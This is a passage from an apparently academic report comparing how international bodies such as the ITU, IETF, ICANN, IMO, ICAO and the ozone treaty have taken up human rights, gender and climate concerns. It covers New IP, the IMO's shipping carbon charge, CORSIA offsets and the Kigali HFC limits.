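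The dispute took place mostly in newspapers, and few of those critics could have objected while the drafts were being written. A campaign group can join a sector, but full membership costs roughly 30,000 Swiss francs a year unless the Council waives the fee, and following a study group requires staff who can read the drafts and travel to the meetings.

Opponents of a second Chinese proposal were in a much stronger position. In September 2019 Huawei, China's industry ministry and two Chinese operators presented "New IP" to the standardization sector's advisory group. They argued that the internet's basic protocol, the rules by which computers address and forward data, could not support future uses such as holographic calls and remote surgery, and that the ITU should plan a replacement. Critics feared that New IP would give network operators, and the governments behind them, more power to identify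 users and cut them off. Huawei denied this and described the proposal as purely technical.

The ITU never adopted New IP. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the existing protocol, replied that extending that protocol could meet the supposed needs, and that replacing it entirely would split the network into parts that could not easily communicate. European governments, the United States and many operators agreed. They had commercial and strategic reasons to oppose New IP as well as concerns about rights, so its defeat is poor evidence that human rights arguments influence the ITU. In 2026 the Internet Society was still preparing to resist "alternative network models" that would centralise control of addressing and routing there.

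### The UN human rights office steps in

In 2021 the UN Human Rights Council asked the UN human rights office to study human rights in technical standard-setting. The office's report, *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), covers the ITU, the IETF and other bodies. It treats standards as decisions about rights even when their drafters do not, because a choice about what data a device sends also determines who can collect it. It finds that companies dominate much of the work and that human rights specialists are largely absent, kept out by fees, technical language and closed documents. It recommends that standards bodies assess the effects on rights before approving a standard, and open their meetings and papers.

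The human rights office could only make recommendations, because it has no authority over the ITU, just as it had none over other agencies when the UN began to mainstream human rights in 1997. Since the recommendations, the ITU's leaders have spoken more about rights. In December 2025 the ITU and the two other main international standards organisations issued a joint statement in Seoul that included a commitment to better understand how standards and human rights affect each other. But the ITU's ordinary approval procedure still appears not to require a check for human rights effects, although adding one was the recommendation most likely to alter a standard.

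Governments' use of human rights language at the ITU is also a poor guide to what they want. In 2025 they negotiated a draft text on digital divides for a policy forum, and the ITU's *Consolidated Contributions to the Report by the Chair of IEG-WTPF* (2025) lists their amendments. Russia proposed opening the text with a reference to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and calling for "non-discriminatory" access to technologies, goods and services. The latter comes close to the claim about states' access that divided the Dubai conference. The United Kingdom proposed deleting a reference to one of the ITU's two gender resolutions, but it was cutting references throughout, so it was probably trying to shorten the draft rather than oppose its aims.

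### Two bodies that governments do not run

Anyone can take part in the IETF without paying a fee, participants decide by rough consensus, and nobody has to adopt the results. In 2017 a research group attached to it published RFC 8280, by Niels ten Oever and Corinne Cath (RFC, for "request for comments", is the name for IETF documents). RFC 8280 links technical properties to rights and gives designers a list of questions. For instance, an engineer who wants every device to carry a permanent number should ask whether someone could use the number to track the device's owner. Updated guidelines, RFC 9620, came out in 2024.

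The guidance is only advice. A working group can publish a standard without answering any of the questions, and it is hard to find a published standard that they changed. Ten Oever himself found in his dissertation, *Wired Norms* (2020), that people who run and design the internet's infrastructure put interconnection first and tend to resist or reshape social and legal norms that do not serve it.

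The IETF has, however, changed designs in ways that protect privacy. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance by American and British agencies in 2013, it declared in RFC 7258 that pervasive monitoring is a technical attack that designers should work to mitigate. Engineers already regarded defending against attacks as their job. One result was the 2018 version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. It hides more of the exchange that sets up a connection, and it drops an older method that allowed anyone who obtained a server's long-term key to decode traffic recorded earlier. Some banks and data centre operators wanted to keep that ability to inspect traffic on their own networks. When the working group refused, these companies obtained a variant from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body. This was forum shopping much as Raustiala and Victor described it,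 but by companies.

The same protection thus made far more progress when presented as security than as a human right. This supports the prediction that a host body acts on concerns that fit its existing purpose. The approach is limited, though, because security arguments do little for rights unrelated to interception, such as access for disabled people.

ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, coordinates the internet's domain names. Until 2016 it worked under a contract with the US government. Alexander (2026), who managed the end of that contract as a US official, thinks ending it weakened the charge that Washington controlled the internet (*ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). Campaigners used the transition to win a bylaw that commits ICANN, within its mission, to respect internationally recognised human rights "as required by applicable law". Under the bylaw, ICANN need not enforce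 anyone else's obligations. The bylaw had no effect until November 2019, when the board approved a framework for interpreting it.

Two decisions allow a rough test of the bylaw.

- ICANN had long required companies that sell domain names to publish the name, address and telephone number of each buyer. Privacy advocates and European data protection authorities objected for years. ICANN had most of the personal details hidden in May 2018, the month in which the EU's data protection regulation, with its heavy fines, took effect. The bylaw was not yet in force.
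- In April 2020, with the bylaw in force, ICANN blocked the sale of the registry for .org, which many charities use, to a private equity firm. Two UN human rights experts had warned about freedom of expression. But California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN as a charity, had also urged it to refuse, and the board emphasised the buyer's debts and the loss of a non-profit owner.

A law with penalties explains the first decision much better than any internal principle does. In the second, human rights may have added to the pressure, but the board had enough other reasons to reach the same result. A decision in which ICANN gave up something it wanted because of the bylaw would be stronger evidence of the bylaw's influence, but no such decision is well known.

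### The ITU's gender resolutions

Gender had an easier start at the ITU. A development sector conference in Valletta adopted a resolution on it in 1998, a year after the UN defined mainstreaming. The Plenipotentiary Conference endorsed it the same year in Resolution 70, which governments have revised repeatedly since. The current text, the ITU's *Resolution 70 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), gives a slightly shortened version of the UN definition in a footnote. CEPT's *Revision to Resolution 70* (2022) and CITEL's *Proposal to Modify Resolution 70* (2022) show that groups of states from Europe and the Americas both proposed amendments that year.

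Its strongest instructions concern the ITU's own staff. At least half of the candidates who advance at each stage of recruitment should be women, and every shortlist that reaches the Secretary-General must include at least one. Governments only encouraged one another "to make efforts" towards balance in delegations, which the ITU does not choose. They also wanted the work to speed up within existing budgets. They argued for it partly on economic grounds, as at the World Bank, saying that unequal access to technology reduces business activity and innovation.

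According to the ITU's *Report on Resolution 70* (2025), women held three of the five posts at the highest appointed grade after two recent appointments. With only five posts, each appointment can move the share by 20 percentage points. Women held 37% of posts at the next grade down and 30% of senior professional posts. The ITU met 53% of the standards in the UN's system-wide plan on gender, up from 47% a year earlier. A new gender and youth office reports to the Secretary-General. In early 2025 it gained a senior adviser to lead it and a junior officer paid for by France.

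Delegations have changed more slowly. Women make up just over a third of delegates overall, and the ITU calls progress "somewhat stalled". Their share differs widely between sectors, and is higher at development meetings than at those where delegates negotiate frequencies and standards.

| Meeting | Women among delegates |
|---|---|
| World radio conference, 2019 | 18% |
| World radio conference, 2023 | 22% |
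| World standardization assembly, 2024 | 26% (target: 35%) |

Wang, Dufour and Gimenez, who coordinate a network for women at the radio conferences, give the first two figures. The third was a record for a standardization assembly outside Geneva, and a campaign before the meeting raised the number of women in leadership positions by 24%. When the ITU asks for balanced delegations, there are few women to draw on, because ministries and regulators send the people they employ. Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's Secretary-General and the first woman to hold the post, writes in *Stronger together* that only 21% of ministers and regulators in the field were women in 2025.

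The difference between staff and delegates resembles what Pollack and Hafner-Burton found at the European Commission, where binding targets worked for appointments the Commission controlled. The ITU's targets are softer, and its record on its own staff is correspondingly mixed.

### The gap among internet users

Resolution 70 also commits the ITU to reducing the gap between women and men online. The ITU estimated that 70% of men and 65% of women used the internet in 2024, and that men outnumbered women online by 189 million, down from 277 million in 2021. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly cited shares of almost 77% and 71%, which the ITU's *Report on the United Nations General Assembly’s Overall Review* (2026) reproduces. The ITU revises its estimates from year to year, so the slightly larger gap does not show that things got worse. Europe, the Americas and the former Soviet region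 have reached parity, while Africa and the Arab states are furthest behind.

The ITU's gender programmes are too small to explain much of the narrowing since 2021. A scheme to teach girls about AI had reached about 470 participants in six countries. Workshops on basic digital skills, which aim to reach a million women and girls by 2030, had about 1,758 participants in 2024. Cheaper phones, wider coverage and rising incomes are more likely explanations. The ITU's most useful contribution may be its statistics, because they let governments and campaigners see where women are missing, although nobody has measured how often governments acted on them.

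Derechos Digitales' *WSIS20 Inputs to the Zero Draft* (2025) makes a related criticism of the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process on digital development that the ITU helps to run. In their 2015 review of the process, governments confined gender to a passage on digital divides, and Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, says they have never built it into the rest of the process. The ITU's own work on gender also focuses mostly on connecting and training more women, and seldom on how the technology works.

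### More women in the room

Resolution 70 has come under some pressure. In September 2025 a group of former Soviet states, including Russia, proposed deleting Resolution 55, the development sector's own gender resolution (RCC, *Proposals on suppression of Resolution 55 (Rev. Kigali, 2022)*, 2025). The proposal may not have been hostile, since Resolution 70 already covers the whole ITU. Governments meeting in Baku that November revised Resolution 55 instead, and its new title refers to gender equality and to girls as well as women.

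At the November 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, governments re-elected Bogdan-Martin, who ran unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Nele Leosk of Estonia unexpectedly defeated the sitting head of the development sector, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe. Two of the five elected leaders are now women, and before this conference only one woman had ever won such a post. Alexander calls this a breakthrough and also welcomes that democracies hold the top jobs. African countries, which include many of those with the widest gender gaps online, now hold none of the five posts.

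The decisions in Doha show less sign of change. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, lists the main priorities agreed by the 179 participating states, including undersea cables, lunar radio frequencies, climate change, children's safety and standards for AI, which governments had fought over separately. Neither gender nor human rights is on the list. Resolution 70 could still be having less visible effects, but gender was more prominent in the elections and in a side event celebrating women leaders than in the published results.

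Having more women as ITU delegates might not change decisions, partly because delegates speak for governments. A woman who represents a ministry at a radio conference argues for the frequencies the ministry wants, as a man would. Equal access to these careers is worth having whether or not it changes decisions, and Resolution 70 deserves some credit for progress on access. But that progress should not count as evidence that the ITU now considers how its standards affect women.

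Standards can affect women differently from men. For years, laboratories tested how much radio energy a mobile phone sends into the head by using a dummy modelled on large male American soldiers. The standards bodies that adopted it, which did not include the ITU, believed that a big head gave a cautious estimate for everyone. Whether they were right is a technical question that somebody has to ask before the standard is final. ITU study groups could ask similar questions about their own drafts by recording whose bodies, voices or habits the test data came from. Leosk will have more freedom than any delegate, since the head of a sector proposes programmes and directs staff, but she was elected to lead the sector that works on connecting people, and a different sector produces the standards.

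## Climate in the shipping, aviation and ozone treaties

Governments instructed two technical bodies to deal with climate, whereas nobody instructed the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to look after human rights. Under Article 2.2 of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, developed countries were to limit emissions from ships and aircraft by "working through" the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The negotiators could not agree which country should answer for a ship's emissions, since a ship can fly Liberia's flag, belong to a Greek family and carry Chinese goods to Germany.

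The Kyoto Protocol's 1997 decision to address shipping and aviation emissions through the IMO and ICAO is the closest precedent for handing a global risk to technical bodies. Both organisations seemed well suited to the task because they had engineers, binding treaties and nearly every government as a member. Yet in December 2026 IMO members again put off a decision on charging ships for their emissions, and ICAO's scheme has not yet required any airline to hand in carbon credits. By contrast, the ozone treaty, which Kyoto had given no such task, has put binding limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a family of warming gases.

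### Efficiency rules that shipyards had already overtaken

Article 2.2 gave the duty to developed countries, because UN climate law then expected rich countries to act first. IMO rules, however, apply to every ship whatever its flag, since an owner can re-register a ship elsewhere within days to escape a rule that binds only some countries. Several large developing countries feared that a universal rule for ships would become a precedent for climate duties on land. Their resistance held up compulsory measures until July 2011, when the IMO's environment committee took the unusual step of voting and adopted efficiency rules by 49 votes to 5, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the opponents.

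The rules amended Annex VI of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. A formula estimates how many grams of carbon dioxide a new ship emits in moving one ton of cargo one nautical mile. Compared with similar ships built around 1999–2008, this figure must be 10% lower from 2015, 20% lower from 2020 and 30% lower from 2025. These were the first compulsory climate rules for a whole international industry, but they were not demanding. The campaign group Transport & Environment pointed out in 2016 that about 70% of the newest container ships already met the 2025 standard.

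In 2018 the IMO adopted a strategy to cut emissions per unit of transport by at least 40% by 2030 and total emissions by at least half by 2050, both compared with 2008. Later rules for existing ships included a yearly rating from A to E. A ship rated E must file an improvement plan but pays no penalty. Another rule set a minimum efficiency, which most owners could meet by limiting engine power. Rutherford, Mao and Comer of the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated in 2020 that this minimum would cut the fleet's 2030 emissions by only about 1%, because most ships already sailed more slowly than the limit would require.

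In 2023 members unanimously adopted a stronger strategy that aimed for net-zero emissions "by or around" 2050, with checkpoints for cutting emissions at least 20% by 2030 and 70% by 2040. The strategy was not legally binding, so they still had to write rules to enforce it.

### What one ship would pay

The Net-Zero Framework, which IMO members approved in April 2025, combines a fuel standard with a charge (Zaritsky and Patrick 2026, *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*). It covers the large ships that produce 85% of the industry's emissions and counts a fuel's emissions from production to combustion. It sets an easier "base" target and a harder "direct compliance" target, and both tighten every year. A ship that misses them pays into an IMO fund, which would reward ships using the cleanest fuels and help poorer countries with the costs.

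The Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping gives the example of a ship that carries 10,000 standard containers across the Pacific and burns 13,400 tons of ordinary fuel in 2028. The fuel contains about 542 million megajoules of energy and causes about 51,700 tons of greenhouse gas emissions (in carbon dioxide equivalents), or 95.3 grams per megajoule. The base limit that year would be 89.57 grams per megajoule and the stricter limit 77.44, according to the targets listed by Bunker Index (2025). Multiplying the ship's excess over each limit by its energy use gives the tons it must pay for.

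| Emissions intensity (grams per megajoule) | Tons | Price per ton | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 77.44 | about 42,000 | none | none |
| From 77.44 to 89.57 | about 6,600 | $100 | $0.66 million |
| From 89.57 to 95.3 | about 3,100 | $380 | $1.18 million |

The owner would owe about $1.84 million, or $36 for each ton the ship emitted. If the ship still burned the same fuel in 2035, the bill at the same prices would be about $6.8 million. The owner could pay less by switching fuel, or could cover the $380 portion, but not the $100 portion, with credits from ships that had beaten the harder target.

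More than four-fifths of this ship's emissions would cost nothing in 2028. The Pacific island states' main complaint was that so much went uncharged, and they had wanted a levy of at least $150 on every ton. *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025) reports that researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the charges to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. Rewards for clean fuels alone might need $12–24 billion a year by the early 2030s. The researchers also expected emissions in 2030 to be only 10% below the 2008 level, half of the cut the IMO's strategy requires.

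### From 63–16 to 57–49

Saudi Arabia forced a vote on the framework and lost by 63 to 16. The European Union, China, India and Brazil voted in favour, and 25 states abstained, including the Pacific islands. The American delegation had walked out earlier that week and urged others to follow, but this had little effect because the United States is not one of the larger shipping nations.

That vote only approved the text. Adopting it required a second meeting and the support of two-thirds of the Annex VI parties that voted, not counting abstentions. Governments would not then each have to ratify it, because an adopted amendment takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object (UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre, 2025). Counting silence as consent is a great advantage of using an existing treaty. The tonnage threshold also gives weight to a few small countries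 with large ship registries, since Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register over 40% of the world's tonnage.

Before the adoption meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened tariffs, sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the framework. Members then voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to postpone the decision by a year. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, broke with the rest of the EU and abstained. India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed* reports that several countries changed position between the earlier vote and this one, which the UCL researchers took as evidence that the threats had worked. They are probably right, though some governments may also have reconsidered because of the cost.

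The United States has one vote out of 176 at the IMO, far less formal power than its shares give it at the World Bank. It instead applied pressure through trade and visas, which the IMO does not control. Zaritsky and Patrick think the United States objects less to taxing shipping than to a tax that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends. American officials also wanted liquefied natural gas, of which the United States is the largest exporter, to count towards compliance. Direct costs can't explain the intensity of the campaign, since an assessment for the IMO put them at about $15 per American a year by 2030.

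Support recovered during 2026. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that 38 of the countries that spoke at a technical meeting in September explicitly backed keeping the charge and 17 opposed it. Supporters made up 69% of the countries that took a side, barely more than the two-thirds needed for adoption, and a country that backs the charge in a working group may still abstain under pressure.

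### A new text in December 2026

Members never tested that majority. The environment committee met from 30 November to 4 December but did not reconvene the session that could have adopted the framework. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines and certification. His concern is reasonable, because flag states and ports must carry out the scheme. But IMO members, unlike WTO members, can adopt rules by vote and have done so. By waiting for unity, they gave a minority a veto that the treaty does not provide.

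Instead, members agreed an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate from April 2027. It would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 1 January 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes. A single target would replace the two, then split into two at an unspecified date. The figures for each year are open to negotiation again. Shipowners could also meet their obligations by investing in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into the fund, as a group including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed. If the investments earn a return, a company could profit from missing its target.

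The working group that prepared the meeting settled one dispute by majority. By the chair's count, delegations favoured by 25 to 19 letting fossil fuel suppliers certify that their production emissions are lower than the standard estimate (Zafeiropoulos, 2026, *The IMO Deferred the Price. It Didn't Defer the Paperwork*). A refiner that flares less gas could then sell ordinary fuel oil that scores better under the future standard. This may encourage cleaner production, or it could just send the cleanest oil to ships and the rest to other users.

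Tuvalu, which had wanted tougher rules, said it would consider taking its case to the International Court of Justice. This kind of forum shopping would give a small state a hearing, but a Court opinion could not set a price on fuel.

### Whether the pollution treaty can hold a charge

Several delegations also argued in November that compulsory contributions fall outside Annex VI and need a separate treaty. Lasek (2026), in *Conventional Fuels the Only Winner as IMO Net-Zero Deal in 2027*, notes that this argument gives any state a reason to object no matter how members adjust the figures. Some developing countries made much the same argument about the efficiency rules in 2011.

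The argument has substance, though it is also convenient for opponents. MARPOL requires an amendment to an annex to relate to that annex's subject, which here is air pollution from ships. When governments wanted companies that receive oil to pay into a fund for victims of tanker spills, they wrote a separate treaty, in 1971. Supporters can reply that the charge is one way for a ship to comply with a fuel standard, which plainly concerns air pollution. They can also point out that the parties would be amending their own treaty, whereas the World Health Assembly had tried to use powers that its founding text did not give it. Spending the money on poorer countries' wider costs is harder to defend as pollution control than collecting it from ships is.

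A separate treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. The framework's supporters would lose the main benefit of using the IMO, where states that stay silent are counted as consenting.

### Compared with what

The case for working through the IMO is that slow progress is better than none, since the pledges governments make under the Paris Agreement do not cover international shipping. Vanuatu's climate minister, who wanted a far tougher scheme, still thought the IMO had "much more teeth" than the UN climate talks. *Rescuing shipping's Net Zero Framework*, by Petroni and Hossfeld, estimates that adopting the framework could decide whether shipping's emissions stay consistent with about 2°C of warming or move towards a 4°C path. Although the talks are deadlocked, they have produced an agreed method for measuring fuels, and shipowners keep ordering vessels that can burn cleaner fuels.

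The IMO's figures show that the industry emitted 33.1% less carbon per unit of transport in 2025 than in 2008, close to the goal of 40% by 2030. The efficiency rules explain only part of this outcome. After 2008, expensive fuel and a glut of ships led owners to sail more slowly, and they also bought larger vessels, which use less fuel for each ton they carry. Impact is weaker still, since an IMO study found that greenhouse gas emissions from all shipping rose by almost 10% between 2012 and 2018. Biofuels made up 1.2% of reported fuel in 2025.

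Comparing the IMO's record with no progress also makes it look better than it should, because governments can regulate shipping regionally. The EU brought shipping into its carbon market in 2024 and began to enforce a fuel standard in 2025. Bureau Veritas' *Net Zero Framework*, an analysis by a company that certifies ships, calculates that the EU's rules would cost ships more in 2030 than the IMO's, though the gap would close by 2035. A coalition of 107 shipping organisations asked the IMO for a workable global deal to prevent a patchwork of regional charges, and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants any IMO measure to replace the regional ones. If a weak global rule did replace them, ships sailing to Europe could pay less than they do now.

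The IMO can regulate voyages that never touch a European port, so a global rule would still be worth having even if it were somewhat less strict. But delay also does harm, because large ships last about 25 years, and one ordered in 2027 to run on fuel oil could still be at sea in 2050.

### Airlines and their offsets

ICAO moved only after the EU threatened to act alone. From 2012 the EU meant to make airlines pay for emissions on all flights to and from Europe, including the part over other countries. The United States, China and India protested, and the US Congress passed a law letting the government bar American airlines from taking part. The EU limited its scheme to flights within Europe to give ICAO time. In 2016 ICAO's members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, or CORSIA.

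Under CORSIA, airlines pay for emissions reductions elsewhere once the industry's emissions exceed a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85% of the 2019 level. They do not have to cut their own emissions. For example, if the routes in the scheme produced 100 million tons in 2019, the baseline is 85 million. If they produce 100 million again this year, the excess is 15%, and every airline has to offset 15% of its own emissions on those routes, even if it has not grown. An airline that emits 1 million tons on them buys 150,000 credits, each representing a ton saved, for instance by protecting a forest.

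Gabbatiss put the IMO's $380 charge at about 20 times the price of a CORSIA credit in April 2025, which implies a credit price of about $19. At that price, the airline in the example would pay less than $3 million. Its fuel for those flights would cost about $250 million at $800 a ton, so the scheme adds about 1% to its fuel bill. That gives the airline very little reason to buy a more efficient aircraft or a cleaner fuel.

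The scheme's record is thinner than its timetable suggests.

- In the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023, airlines owed nothing. ICAO had planned to use the average of 2019 and 2020 as the baseline, but the pandemic made 2020 abnormally low, and ICAO's council switched to 2019 alone. Traffic stayed below that level.
- For 2024 to 2026 airlines do owe credits, but they have until January 2028 to hand them in. About 130 countries joined this voluntary phase. China, India, Russia and Brazil did not, and a route counts only if both ends are in the scheme.
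- From 2027 the scheme becomes compulsory for all countries with a large share of air traffic.

The credits may also not represent real savings. Probst and colleagues reviewed studies of carbon projects in *Nature Communications* in 2024 and found that fewer than 16% of the credits issued by those projects represented real reductions. CORSIA's current rules exclude many older credits and bar countries from counting the reductions they sell towards their own climate pledges, so the credits it accepts are probably better than that average. But even under these rules, nobody can prove that a forest would have disappeared without the payment. CORSIA also does not cover the warming from aircraft vapour trails.

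ICAO's members accepted CORSIA because it required so little of airlines, and its existence then became an argument against the EU's stricter scheme. CORSIA has had little effect so far, although ICAO adopted it within four years of the EU's retreat.

### Refrigerants in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made Kyoto's task harder by encouraging substitutes that warm the climate, mostly hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs can trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed that the ozone treaty should cover them as well. India, China and the Gulf states resisted, arguing that gases harmless to ozone belonged in the climate treaties. The shipping charge now faces almost the same objection. Supporters answered that the ozone treaty had created the market for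 HFCs, and that its members could extend it if they ratified the change. All the parties agreed to an amendment in Kigali in October 2016.

Johnson and Urpelainen's theory fits this history well, since governments linked the two issues where one treaty was undermining the other's aim. The amendment limits each country's production and consumption of HFCs but does not ban them. The limits tighten in steps and differ between groups of countries.

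| Group | Baseline years | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% cut by 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% cut by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, the Gulf states and a few others | 2024–26 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% cut by 2047 |

Countries measure the HFC limits by warming effect, not weight, so a country can comply by moving from a very strong warming gas to a milder one before it gives up HFCs altogether. Agreement required later baselines, which gave countries a reason to use more HFCs before those baselines were set. The IMO cannot offer countries different schedules, because ships would change flags to get the easier one. It can compensate poorer countries only with money, and the United States most dislikes the fund that would provide it.

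The ozone treaty also has a fund, which developed countries have paid into from their own budgets since 1991 to cover the extra cost of compliance in developing countries. For example, it pays for the new equipment an air conditioner factory needs to handle a flammable replacement gas. Developed countries promised it $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Legislatures approve this money, whereas the IMO's fund would collect it directly from shipowners, so the ozone fund avoids the American complaint about global taxes.

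The amendment also bars its parties from trading HFCs with countries that have not joined, starting in 2033. The original treaty had a similar rule, which helped to persuade every UN member to ratify. The HFC rule has not yet taken effect, so if it has influenced ratification so far, it is because countries expect it.

More than 160 parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment, including China and India. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with considerable Republican support. American chemical companies had patented replacements and wanted a market for them. The shipping framework has no comparable American group that stands to gain, and it threatens oil exporters' sales. Kigali's success therefore owes a good deal to an easier problem as well as to better design, since the number of manufacturers was limited and substitutes were already on sale.

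The treaty's scientific advisers estimated in 2022 that controlling HFCs would avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The estimate assumes full compliance and compares the result with a world without controls, although the EU, Japan and others had begun to restrict HFCs anyway. Most developing countries have had a limit only since 2024, and India's has not yet taken effect.

The best early test of compliance is HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant, which the amendment requires factories to destroy as far as practicable. Using atmospheric measurements, Adam and colleagues reported in 2024 that emissions had fallen since 2019 but were still several times higher than expected from governments' reports. Governments have corrected this kind of discrepancy before. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned ozone-destroying gas, were rising again, and they later traced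 much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and within about two years emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

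## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Scientists can check governments' reports on HFCs against measurements of the air. Few other attempts to mainstream a concern allow such a check, and the evidence on most of them becomes scarce soon after a body adopts a rule. The table compares the seven cases, with separate rows for shipping and the ozone treaty because their results differ so much.

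| Host body and concern | Tool, and who wanted it | Whom it bound | Output | Outcome | Impact | When powerful members objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank: gender | Gender tag with a target; women's networks, donor governments, Bank staff | Managers only | 65% of new operations designed to close gender gaps in fiscal 2019 | Some legal reforms; few more of the most ambitious projects | Not measured overall | Strategy survived a change of US policy |
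| World Bank: climate | Spending target; Bank presidents, European governments | Managers only | Climate share of lending to governments up from 32% to 49% | Probably a small shift in lending | Forecasts only | Bank dropped the target |
| World Bank: human rights | Safeguards and a complaints panel; campaigners | Borrowers, through loan agreements | Ten standards, 186 complaints | Remedies in some projects | Not measured overall | Treaties stayed out of loan conditions |
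| WTO: environment, health, gender | Rulings, waivers, declarations; the United States on turtles, developing countries on medicines | All members, for rulings and treaty texts | Shrimp ruling, Doha declaration, fisheries agreement | Fairer US shrimp rules; less fear of lawsuits over medicines | Unknown for turtles | United States shut down appeals |
| Trade agreements: rights, gender, environment | Conditions on market access; EU, United States, unions | The parties, under some clauses | 54 agreements with enforceable environmental clauses | Limited in Cambodia and Guatemala | Less forest loss in one study | Importers rarely pressed strong partners |
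| Telecommunications bodies: rights, gender | Resolutions, guidelines; some governments, UN officials, researchers | Hardly anyone | ITU gender resolution, a sentence in a treaty preamble | More women delegates; no well-known standard changed on human rights grounds | Gap online narrower, mostly for other reasons | United States and others refused to sign the treaty |
| Shipping and aviation: climate | Efficiency rules, offsets, a planned charge; EU, Pacific islands | Shipowners, for efficiency | Efficiency rules in 2011, offsets in 2016 | Carbon per unit of transport down by a third, partly from slower sailing | Shipping emissions up almost 10% from 2012 to 2018 | Members twice put off the charge |
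| Ozone treaty: climate | Limits on HFCs; Micronesia and Mauritius | Parties that ratified | Kigali Amendment | HFC-23 emissions down, but above reported levels | Forecasts only | Objectors won later deadlines |

Every host body produced documents, but behaviour changed less, and usually partly for other reasons. Only researchers on trade agreements measured impact against a comparison group, and their most encouraging result, on forests, is based on ten agreements.

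### Studies of several organisations

Research on larger numbers of organisations finds the same decline from output to outcome. Kural, Dellmuth and Gustafsson (2021), in *International organizations and climate change adaptation*, built a dataset on how non-environmental organisations worked on adaptation between 1990 and 2017. Stockholm University's *Increased engagement in climate adaptation among 30 international organizations* reports that engagement was consistent across regions and nine fields other than climate. But engagement is an output, and *Mainstreaming climate adaptation*, a review of published studies, finds that most cases produced policy outputs and only a minority led to outcomes.

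To explain why organisations differ, Hafner-Burton and Pollack considered how easily campaigners could get into each one and how well it could carry out its own policies. The UN Development Programme was open to campaigners but struggled to carry out its policies, because it worked through 132 country offices and needed each government's consent. It took up gender early, yet evaluators later called gender "largely untreated terrain" in the countries where it worked. The World Bank was more closed and took up gender later, but it then did more because managers in Washington made most decisions and borrowers needed the money.

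They counted mainly procedures, such as training and checklists, so the Bank's lead is mostly in output. Their scheme also fits some bodies they did not examine. Campaigners struggle to gain access to the ITU, its standards are voluntary, and little has changed there on human rights. Access to the WTO was also difficult, but until 2019 its judges could issue binding rulings.

The European Union fits less well. Hafner-Burton and Pollack classed it as open and strong, which should have given it the best record, but their later study found that many of the European Commission's departments listed no gender activity. An organisation's strength apparently matters little if its officials have no reason to use it.

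Risby and Todd (2011), in *Mainstreaming Gender Equality*, a working paper for the African Development Bank, reviewed aid agencies' evaluations of their work on gender. The Bank had never evaluated its own work on gender. Risby and Todd collected about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010 and kept the 26 that examined gender across a whole theme or organisation. They left out academic studies and managers' reviews of their own work. They coded the 26 evaluations for four conditions that mainstreaming seemed to need: committed leaders, enough money and staff, suitable procedures, and incentives.

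They found all four inadequate. Agencies introduced action plans and toolkits but soon stopped using them. UNICEF's evaluators interviewed 94 people who were not gender specialists, and only two of them had gender equality as a key assignment. At the World Food Programme, staff put stock phrases from the gender policy into their performance reports. The recorded results came mostly from health and education. Data were so scarce that Risby and Todd scaled back their plan to document results and concentrated on procedures.

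Many of the evaluations blamed weak incentives, but Risby and Todd warn that this diagnosis was "almost entirely hypothetical", because no agency had a coherent system of incentives to evaluate. The World Bank's gender tag has since provided something close to a test. Managers had a target, and the number of tagged projects rose sharply, but the share of the most ambitious ones barely changed. The European Commission's recruitment targets for women worked better because they measured the outcome the Commission wanted.

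### Targets and safeguards

A target applies to almost every project but requires little of each one. A safeguard covers a narrower set of harms, but it gives people outside the Bank a way to enforce it. The villagers in Uganda could start an investigation that managers did not want, whereas nobody can file a complaint that a project deserved a better gender score.

Targets and safeguards also differ in how long they last. The Bank's 45% climate target lasted two and a half years, while a borrower's duties on resettlement remain in its loan agreement. But safeguards can weaken less visibly, through interpretation, as the Cambodian microfinance borrowers found.

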